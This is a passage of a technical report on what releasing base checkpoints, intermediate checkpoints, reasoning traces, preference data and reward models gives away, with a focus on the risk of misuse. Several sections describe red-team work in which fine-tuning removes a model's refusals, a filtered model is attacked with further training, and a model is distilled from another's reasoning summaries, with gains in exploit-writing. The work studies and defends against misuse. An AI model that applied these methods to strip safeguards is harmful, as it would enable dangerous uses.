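The same ambiguity affects statistics about open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts the fine-tunes and adaptations that start from each model family, using the "base model" tag on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In February 2026, 69% of new ones started from Qwen models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads in the report's data. Most people who adapt open models probably have a suitable starting point already, and few could train a trillion-weight base. Companies with Cursor's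 resources would gain the most from receiving a very large new base.

For these companies, the main saving may be time. Kimi K2.5 let Cursor sell competitive models before it had one of its own. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### When the final weights are public

OpenAI released the finished weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It reports that the larger one took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million. OpenAI didn't release a base checkpoint for either model and gave no reason in its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), or on its help page. The newsletter Turing Post speculates that OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing the finished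 models, such as letting people customize them and run them on their own machines, would also apply to the base checkpoints.

A base checkpoint would have been useful to researchers and to people who wanted a cleaner start for retraining. It is less clear that it would have helped anyone misuse the models, because an attacker can already remove the finished model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. An attacker who fine-tuned the finished model would also keep its reasoning and tool use, which the base lacks.

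OpenAI's own safety tests provide evidence for this argument. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good RL infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. To do this, they applied OpenAI's RL methods to a nearly finished checkpoint.

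The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning of the training settings, it kept its scores on general benchmarks. An attacker who wants a capable model that doesn't refuse therefore gains little from a base model.

They next tried to increase the model's biological capabilities by training it on biology tasks with a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

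Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The researchers used 264 hacking challenges, but the improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Every model they tested scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches rather than from gaps in security knowledge, although OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for this kind of work.

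OpenAI judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk and concluded that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. The comparison with other open models was rough because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The others might also have improved with fine-tuning, so the test may overstate what gpt-oss added. It may also understate the absolute danger, because the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and later attackers may have better methods.

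The test also leaves out further pretraining, for which a base model is the natural starting point and would help an attacker most. Wallace and colleagues started only from the nearly finished model, and they acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might add more dangerous knowledge than RL did. To measure a base model's uplift, researchers would have to give it and the finished model the same extra pretraining and post-training, then compare both the scores and the cost.

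Their results still suggest that the difference would be modest for gpt-oss. The finished model would have learned from all the biological and hacking data that the base had. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* uses similar reasoning for a later pair of models fine-tuned to classify content. It applies the earlier worst-case results to them because OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is weaker for a base model, which might be easier to retrain, but a developer could use it to decide which extra tests to run.

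Outsiders can also partly approximate a withheld base from a released finished model, so withholding the base gives less protection than it appears to. A developer that has published its final weights therefore needs a specific reason to think the base would help an attacker. Commercial reasons for withholding it may be stronger, because a rival could save time by training its own style of assistant from the base.

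### Checkpoints from partway through training

Testing a final model shows researchers what training produced, but not when or why each ability appeared. With intermediate checkpoints, they can run the same test at many points in training and see whether the score rose gradually or jumped. If the developer has also published the training data in order, researchers can look up what the model was trained on just before a jump. A sudden gain on a mathematics test, for example, might follow a batch of textbooks or a web page that contained the answers.

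Ettinger and colleagues published both the data and the checkpoints from each stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can also test how a dataset affects the model. They can continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the dataset and one without it. If everything else is the same, a difference in the results comes from the dataset. NVIDIA's test of its legal data worked in a similar way. The findings from such a test apply only to that point in training, since the same data might have a different effect earlier or later. Small effects require repeated runs to separate them from chance.

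*Nemotron 3 Super* gives an example of what researchers can learn from earlier weights. During training, NVIDIA noticed that a growing share of the updates to individual weights were exactly zero, reaching 7% by the end. The company compared the weights after 0.5 trillion tokens with those after 23 trillion and found that some channels had shrunk almost to zero.

NVIDIA suspected that the low-precision number format it was using to save computation was causing the zero updates. It trained two identical smaller models on 1 trillion tokens each, one in the low-precision format and one in a more precise format. The low-precision model had about three times as many zero updates. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained low-precision model to the more precise format, the count returned to normal. This suggested that the main cause was rounding, which turned very small updates into zero. A researcher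 with only the final weights could have seen the faded channels, but would have needed intermediate checkpoints to watch them fade or to switch formats partway through training.

The value of an intermediate checkpoint to someone rebuilding a model depends mostly on whether the base model is public. Pretraining Olmo 3's largest model cost about $2.3 million in processor time. If every token costs the same to process, a checkpoint from 90% of the way through saves about $2.1 million, leaving $0.2 million to finish the run. A developer that keeps the base model private but publishes a late checkpoint therefore still saves others most of the pretraining cost.

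If the base model is also public, an earlier checkpoint can help someone who wants to change the last part of pretraining, though it saves no training for someone who wants the same model. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end so that the model settles, and they often save their best data for this period. A recipient could train the finished base further, but would have to raise the learning rate again and risk losing some of what the model had learned. With a checkpoint from just before the final phase, they can substitute their own medical or legal text for the developer's data while the learning rate falls.

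Published checkpoints can also help rebuilders cut failing runs short. A team training a similar model can compare its scores with Olmo 3's after the same number of tokens and stop early if it is far behind. A calculation based only on processor-hours doesn't include this saving, which is probably largest for inexperienced teams because they have no earlier runs of their own for comparison.

Intermediate checkpoints add little misuse risk if a stronger base model is already public, unless they predate a safeguard. For example, if a developer trains a model on unfiltered data and later tries to make it forget dangerous material, every checkpoint from before that attempt still contains the material. Developers should therefore check which safeguards were in place at each checkpoint, rather than assume that an older, weaker one is safer.

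### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can make a base model safer by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The base model and every earlier checkpoint then lack that knowledge, and so does the finished model unless post-training adds it back. The developer can't rely on refusals to make the base model safer, because it trains the model to refuse only after pretraining.

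O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without the documents they had filtered out as related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. They resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

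Casper and colleagues put the filter's compute use at less than 1% of that used to train the model. However, the filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A base model trained on the filtered data might be less useful to a biologist even if its general scores don't change.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the information or can't easily find it, and much less against an expert who can supply the missing documents.

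Results from gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out some harmful material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether halving them had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. Contrary to their expectations, o4-mini did no better on biology after the same training against refusals, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

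Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering failed, but the comparison mainly tests reducing the material rather than removing it. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, removing half of them still leaves five hundred in the training data. The two models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect. The result is good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on partial reduction, but it does little to show that thorough removal would fail.

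The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, which shares authors with *Deep Ignorance*, finds that filtering works best when a capability depends on a whole field of technical knowledge. It has worked poorly for general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and for some narrow scientific topics. The review leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters. A developer may not learn that a filter was too weak until the end of an expensive training run.

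Before releasing a filtered base model, a developer should therefore attack it with further training, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and report how much data and compute it took to restore the missing ability. The developer should also keep the removed documents private, because an attacker could use them to put the knowledge back without having to assemble a training set.

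## Synthetic reasoning traces

Someone who has a base checkpoint still has to train it to reason. Fine-tuning it on another model's reasoning traces can do much of what reinforcement learning did for R1-Zero at far lower cost, if someone has already paid to train that other model.

### How to make a trace dataset

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) made two large trace datasets in a typical way. They gathered about 311,000 questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice questions on medicine and algebra. Two open-weight teacher models each wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. A program checked each answer against the known one, and the teacher retried any question it got wrong, up to a fixed number of times. The researchers kept only the traces that ended in the right answer, more than 280,000 from each teacher, and fine-tuned smaller student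 models to reproduce the traces and answers.

The filter checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. A model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time, and about two thirds of the time it passes at least once in four tries, so some of the traces probably contain faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer. Developers can add checks to improve the data. DeepSeek, for example, also removed traces that were hard to read.

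A student learns more from a trace than from an answer alone because the trace breaks a hard prediction into easy ones. If the question is 47 times 36, a student that sees only the answer, 1,692, has to learn to produce it in one step. A trace might show that 47 times 30 is 1,410, that 47 times 6 is 282, and that the sum is 1,692. Each step follows from earlier text that the student can read, and the same steps work for other numbers. Long traces also contain checks, false starts and corrections, so the student can learn to detect its own mistakes.

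To measure the difference, Griot and colleagues trained student models on full traces, on traces that another model had shortened to about a seventh of their length, and on answers alone. The table shows the students' overall accuracy, in percent, after a light form of fine-tuning on the larger teacher's data.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion weights | 52.8 | 50.6 | 39.0 |
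| Llama, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 86.2 | 83.0 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave better results than shortened ones in every configuration tested, but the gap here was only two to four points. Cutting off the full traces at a similar length usually gave the same or worse results than the shortened traces, so it matters which steps remain. A developer that publishes condensed traces to protect its model may therefore still give away most of the full traces' value for training other models.

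### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller open models. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) lists the six as Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

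DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen base directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether the students could have learned as much without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both this model and the students.

| Benchmark | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
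| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. The comparison used only one reinforcement learning run with early 2025 methods, and a better run might have closed part of the gap. The distilled model also benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, since R1 needed a lot of it before it could generate the traces. However, a recipient of the traces does not have to repeat that training.

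Training on the traces also improved a large model. While building R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base checkpoint on the same 800,000 samples, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 78.1%. A final round of reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points but improved general chat much more.

The value of this dataset changed abruptly when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had spent $10,000 creating the 800,000 samples used to fine-tune R1, or a little over a cent per sample. Before the release, an outsider would first have had to train a model like R1 to generate similar data for that amount. Afterwards, anyone could download R1 and generate new traces. DeepSeek never published its samples, but this hardly mattered because others soon made their own. One public collection, OpenThoughts-114k, contains 114,000 examples with traces from R1.

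### How far a thousand examples go

A trace dataset can also be tiny. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini and cut them to 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights on this set raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Forcing the model to reason for longer raised the score to 56.7%.

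Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for the carefully selected thousand and 36.7% for a random thousand. The full set took 394 processor-hours and the selected set took 7, which at $2 an hour comes to $788 and $14. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the full set beat the careful selection by one problem, and the careful selection beat the random one by four. The ranking is plausible, but the exact gaps could easily be due to chance.

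Fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning traces can work because most of the reasoning ability is already in the model. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code that the base model had already been trained on a lot of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it had collected. Fine-tuning mainly trains the model to use that ability consistently and at length.

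More examples still help. DeepSeek's first fine-tuning round for R1 used only thousands of traces and brought V3's base model to 59.0% on AIME, compared with the 78.1% it reached with 800,000 samples. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on growing sets of synthetic traces. The model scored 67.0% on MATH-500 with 5,000 examples, 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. Its programming score fell slightly, perhaps because the traces had a mathematical style that didn't suit code.

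Small sets also do less for subjects that depend on knowledge. *m1* (2025) applied the s1 recipe to medicine, using sets of 1,000 and 23,000 traces. Training the 7-billion-parameter students took minutes on eight processors. Among the remaining errors, the researchers found that missing medical knowledge was a main obstacle, and longer reasoning couldn't fix it. A thousand traces can teach a student to consider several diagnoses, but not give it facts about a disease they never mention.

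These results suggest that a well-chosen thousand traces could be the most valuable part of the file. A developer that wants to publish a small sample as a harmless preview while it decides about the rest should estimate the uplift from that sample separately.

### Exact traces and summaries

Many developers of closed models show customers only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an experiment on how much this protects against distillation. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the summaries customers can see and the other on the exact traces. Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results.

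The scores below come from a 2026 Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. Each student could use about 520,000 tokens, the largest allowance in the experiment.

| Test | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|
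| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Exact traces were clearly better at this allowance. Students trained on them also improved at writing exploits, even though the teacher's tasks had been defensive. Developers therefore can't assume that a trace dataset is harmless just because every task in it was.

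However, the reinforcement learning mattered at least as much as the traces. The student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces had scored before it. Exact traces therefore save a recipient who can run reinforcement learning the extra training needed to close the remaining gap of 8 to 10 points. OpenAI's scores don't show how much training that would take.

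The result also reversed when the students had only about 16,000 tokens to reason with. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench, and the one trained on long traces scored 13.6. A likely reason is that students trained on long traces write long traces themselves and run out of tokens. Griot and colleagues similarly found that students trained on full traces hit the length limit on up to 15% of questions.

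The published account omits the student's name and size, the number of traces, and the student's score before this training. Without that earlier score, readers can't tell how much training on the summaries improved performance. It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave the two students the same amount of text. If both saw the same tasks, the one given exact traces probably trained on many more tokens, which could explain some of its lead. That student still scored far below its teacher's class, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

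Zhang and colleagues tested whether outsiders need the exact traces. They rebuilt training data from a closed model's answers and summaries and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen student on it. The first version of their paper reported 77.6% on MATH-500, against 56.8% for the same student trained directly on the answers and summaries. That comparison overstates the gain, because training directly on the answers and summaries had made the student worse. The current version, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the closed model, includes the student without fine-tuning and one trained on R1's freely available traces. JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

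| Training data for the Qwen student | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Rebuilt data | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| R1's traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |

Training on the rebuilt data raised the student model's score by about 5 points on MATH-500 and 15 on JEEBench. This was 4 points higher than training on R1's traces on MATH-500, and no higher on JEEBench. A second student, from the Llama family, did better with R1's traces on both tests. However, GPT-5.4 mini is only about as strong as R1 in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues expect the rebuilt data to help more when the closed model is far ahead of every open one.

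In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) found larger gains on tasks that take many steps. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, where a model operates everyday apps by writing code, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. The teacher's actions in these tasks are visible even when its reasoning isn't, and they provide a lot of information. With a weaker open-weight teacher, training on its actions alone raised the AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of its reasoning raised it to 35%.

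As long as the developer sells access to the model, withholding exact traces therefore slows a determined recipient but doesn't stop them. The delay may be cheap to overcome. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for the 10,000 responses behind their main result, not including the cost of training. Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so people who can't see it may step in too late.

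### When the teacher grades the student

A student model trained on a fixed set of traces learns only from situations its teacher got into. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it may have no example of how to continue from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher correct the student's own attempts token by token. NVIDIA used this method to merge its specialist models into Nemotron 3 Ultra.

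Alibaba's Qwen team used both kinds of distillation for its smaller models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each student was first trained on a fixed set of teacher responses, then on its own responses as graded by a teacher. For the student with 8 billion weights, the team compared this second stage with reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Processor-hours |
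|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher responses | 55.0 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, about $3,600 instead of $36,000 at $2 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of training the teacher. The method is efficient because the teacher can mark exactly where an attempt went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, so it takes many attempts to identify which steps helped.

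Access to a teacher can also replace many traces. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, fine-tuned a Qwen base model with 8 billion weights on 400,000 traces, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. Lu extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million traces. On-policy distillation raised the model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Lu estimated that this used about nine times less compute than fine-tuning on more traces if the traces already exist, and about thirty times less if someone has to generate them.

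This makes continuing access to a teacher more valuable than a fixed dataset, because the student's mistakes change as it improves and a fixed dataset can't be adapted to the new ones. The teacher may not need to give much feedback, either. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) found that feedback on one or two tokens per attempt, about 0.05% of the total, usually worked as well as feedback on all of them. The experiments covered nine teacher-student pairs in mathematics, with further checks on code.

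On-policy distillation can fail. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small student trained with the standard method improved on logic puzzles, then collapsed partway through training and never caught up with its teacher. A modified version avoided this collapse. It also raised the AIME 2024 score of a student with 1.7 billion weights from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning alone had reached about 25%.

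On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but commercial services for the strongest models generally don't supply them. Customers can still ask such a service to grade attempts in words, which gives a weaker signal. A developer that releases a model's final weights has therefore already released something more useful than its traces, and publishing the traces as well mainly saves recipients the work of generating them. A developer that publishes the traces but keeps the weights private gives recipients a fixed amount of help, because the traces can't provide feedback on new errors made by a recipient's own student model.

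### How much a new set adds

A student's base model limits what it can gain from any set of traces. DeepSeek's Qwen students all learned from the same samples, but their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 28.9% with 1.5 billion weights to 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Size alone didn't determine the scores, since the Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, slightly below the 32-billion-weight Qwen student. A recipient who can run only a very small model gains much less from a trace dataset than one with a good large base. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a student's abilities also depend on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller has and how much compute they have for training.

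This limit is not absolute. Reinforcement learning can take a student further, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, and the logic-puzzle student trained with the modified method eventually outscored its teacher. In such cases, the traces are a cheap starting point for further training, which might cost much more than the traces saved.

For most subjects, a new dataset's value is limited more by the good traces that are already free. OpenThoughts has grown from 114,000 examples to 1.2 million. Griot and colleagues made their traces with models that anyone can download. The s1 researchers first used Gemini, a closed model, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that their updated version, s1.1, uses traces from R1 instead. A new set of mathematics traces is valuable only to the extent that it is better than all of these, and that advantage shrinks whenever somebody releases a stronger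 open-weight model.

A recipient sometimes doesn't need a stronger teacher. The AI company CTGT trained models for financial reasoning, some on their own traces and some on traces from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger Chinese open-weight model. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that a model trained on its own traces scored as well as one trained on DeepSeek's. The students also didn't pick up the teacher's censorship of topics sensitive in China. CTGT sells models for finance, and its results cover one narrow subject, but they show why comparing a student's scores before and after training can mislead. If a student improves by ten points on a developer's traces but would have improved as much on its own, the developer's traces added nothing.

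A developer should therefore estimate the uplift of a new set of traces by fine-tuning three copies of the same student model: one on the new traces, one on the best free traces for the same tasks, and one on correct solutions that the student wrote itself. Each copy should get the same amount of compute and the same reinforcement learning afterwards. The uplift is the first copy's lead over the better of the other two, and the saving is what it would cost to close that lead without the new traces.

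OpenAI compared exact traces only with summaries from the same teacher. That comparison is useful for deciding what paying customers should see. Deciding whether to publish the traces would also require testing a student trained on the best open-weight model's work on the same security tasks. If that student scored close to 36 on ExploitBench, publication would add little. If no open-weight model could solve enough of the tasks to produce a useful dataset, publication would give outsiders data they couldn't yet make themselves.

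## Preference datasets and reward models

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether a reply comforts someone whose presentation went badly. When a program can't check the response, developers train models on judgments of which response is better. They can train the language model on those judgments directly or use them to train a reward model, so publishing either the dataset or the reward model reveals much of the information in the other.

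### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Suppose a reward model scores two explanations of why the sky is blue, giving 2.0 to a simple one and 0.5 to one about the fourth power of the wavelength. The difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the simple explanation 82% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

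To train the reward model, a developer shows it many pairs and penalizes it by the negative log of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. If the judge chose the simple explanation, the penalty is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the judge chose the other one, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes the scores much harder in the opposite direction.

The reward model then guides reinforcement learning by scoring several of the language model's responses to each prompt. Developers usually penalize the language model for diverging too far from its starting version, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data.

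### Training on the pairs directly

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Call the starting model's probability for a response π₀ and the trained model's probability π. If the drift penalty has strength β, the best possible trained model makes π proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Rearranging this gives r = β log(π/π₀), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

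P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Every quantity on the right side of the formula comes from the language model itself. If β is 0.1 and training has made A twenty times more likely and B twenty times less likely, the formula gives a 65% chance that a judge prefers A. Training adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the judge's choices.

A developer that publishes its preference pairs but withholds its reward model has withheld little, because recipients can run DPO on the pairs or train their own reward model. Likewise, someone with only the reward model can use it to score new responses and build new pairs.

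The substitution is imperfect because a fixed set of pairs can't respond to what the model currently gets wrong. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared DPO on fixed pairs with an online version while building version 1.5 of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. In the online version, the model writes new responses during training, a judge scores them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt form a new pair. The table shows average scores for a model with 8 billion weights.

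| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Fixed pairs | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| New pairs from a judge | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Fixed pairs, then new ones | 55.4 | 53.5 |

Training on the fixed pairs raised scores on the held-out benchmarks by 1.5 points, and training on the new pairs raised them by 2.7. The fixed pairs mattered more for the 70-billion-parameter model, which gave short, brittle answers when trained only online, so Xu and colleagues trained it on fixed pairs first.

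### Reward models that write a judgment first

A generative reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of responses before it scores them, whereas a Bradley–Terry model produces a number without an explanation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA built a generative reward model from a Qwen reasoning model with 235 billion weights. NVIDIA's model gives each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

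NVIDIA trained this model with reinforcement learning to match people's judgments. The reward starts at zero and drops by one for each point of error in the two scores and the ranking. Suppose people scored the responses 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model gives 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1. The model is off by one on both the first score and the ranking, so its reward is −2. A badly formatted judgment lowers the reward by ten points. NVIDIA also showed the model each pair in both orders, so that it wouldn't learn to favor whichever response came first.

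Generative judging takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair of 16 responses to a prompt would take 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built its larger reward model from Ultra's SFT checkpoint, which has 550 billion weights, and used more training data. The new reward model can also follow written principles. In its model card, NVIDIA (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Los Angeles. In one response, the assistant admits it has no live data, and in the other, it describes typical temperatures. The principle favors admitting the limitation.

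NVIDIA used this reward model to train a chat specialist, one of the teachers it later distilled into the final model. After each round of training, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the principles let NVIDIA change what it rewarded between rounds without retraining the reward model. The final model's score on Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 60.3 to 63.8 during distillation, but it is hard to tell how much this approach contributed because that stage combined more than ten teachers.

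NVIDIA released the reward model in June 2026 under a license that allows commercial use. Running it takes at least 16 H100 processors, or eight newer ones. At $2 per processor-hour, 16 would cost $768 a day, so a small group would probably choose a smaller judge. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA itself trained a variant that reasons more briefly. It compared every response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 instead of comparing the responses with each other.

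### What these artifacts save

Human preference data is expensive because people have to read long responses carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the datasets behind NVIDIA's reward models, contains more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, including programming and multilingual tasks. If three people each spent 15 minutes on every sample at $40 an hour (invented figures), 40,000 samples would cost $1.2 million. NVIDIA published the dataset under a license that lets anyone reuse it, so someone who received a similar dataset now would save much less.

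AI judges have lowered the cost further. During online DPO for the smaller Apertus model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.9 million responses in less than 12 hours on eight computers with four processors each. At $2 per processor-hour, the scoring cost at most $768, or about a fortieth of a cent per response.

Xu and colleagues used only the prompts in an existing preference dataset from Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3. They discarded its responses and preference labels, had 24 models write new responses, and had a larger Qwen model score them.

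Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested how well general models can replace trained reward models. They had GPT-5 write a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A general model then judged each response on every criterion and gave it an overall score, while small programs checked exact requirements such as length. The table shows how accurately each scorer picked the better response on two benchmarks.

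| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a trained reward model with 8 billion weights | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B as a plain judge | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with checklists and programs | 85.1 | 91.1 |

With the checklists and programs, the general model did about as well as the trained one. Using this method as the reward in reinforcement learning also raised the average scores of four language models by 4.7 to 8.7 points on writing and instruction-following tests. The trained model is much smaller, which is still an advantage because a developer may need millions of scores.

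A reward model's lead over general models can disappear quickly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reported 82.4% on RM-Bench in May 2025, about ten points above the previous best. NVIDIA (2025) reported 87.3% in December for the generative reward model it used with Nemotron 3 Nano. By May 2026, the plain Qwen judge in the table scored 87.5%, although Weng and colleagues had given it no reward-model training.

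Human judgments still matter, partly because the general models now used as judges were trained on them. New human judgments are probably most valuable where those models judge poorly, such as in less common languages or specialist work. To estimate a dataset's uplift, a developer should compare a model trained on it with one trained on the same prompts but with labels from the best public judge model.

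### Do better scores produce better models?

The evidence suggests that relying on the reward model's benchmark score instead of running that experiment would be a mistake. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight reward models closely matched to the language model they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the resulting language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model, though the differences between the language models are small enough to be due to chance.

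*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports a case in which two judges with similar benchmark scores produced very different models. Qwen3-14B, a general model, and RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judges scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, and rewards rose steadily during training under both. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general tasks, science, code and following instructions.

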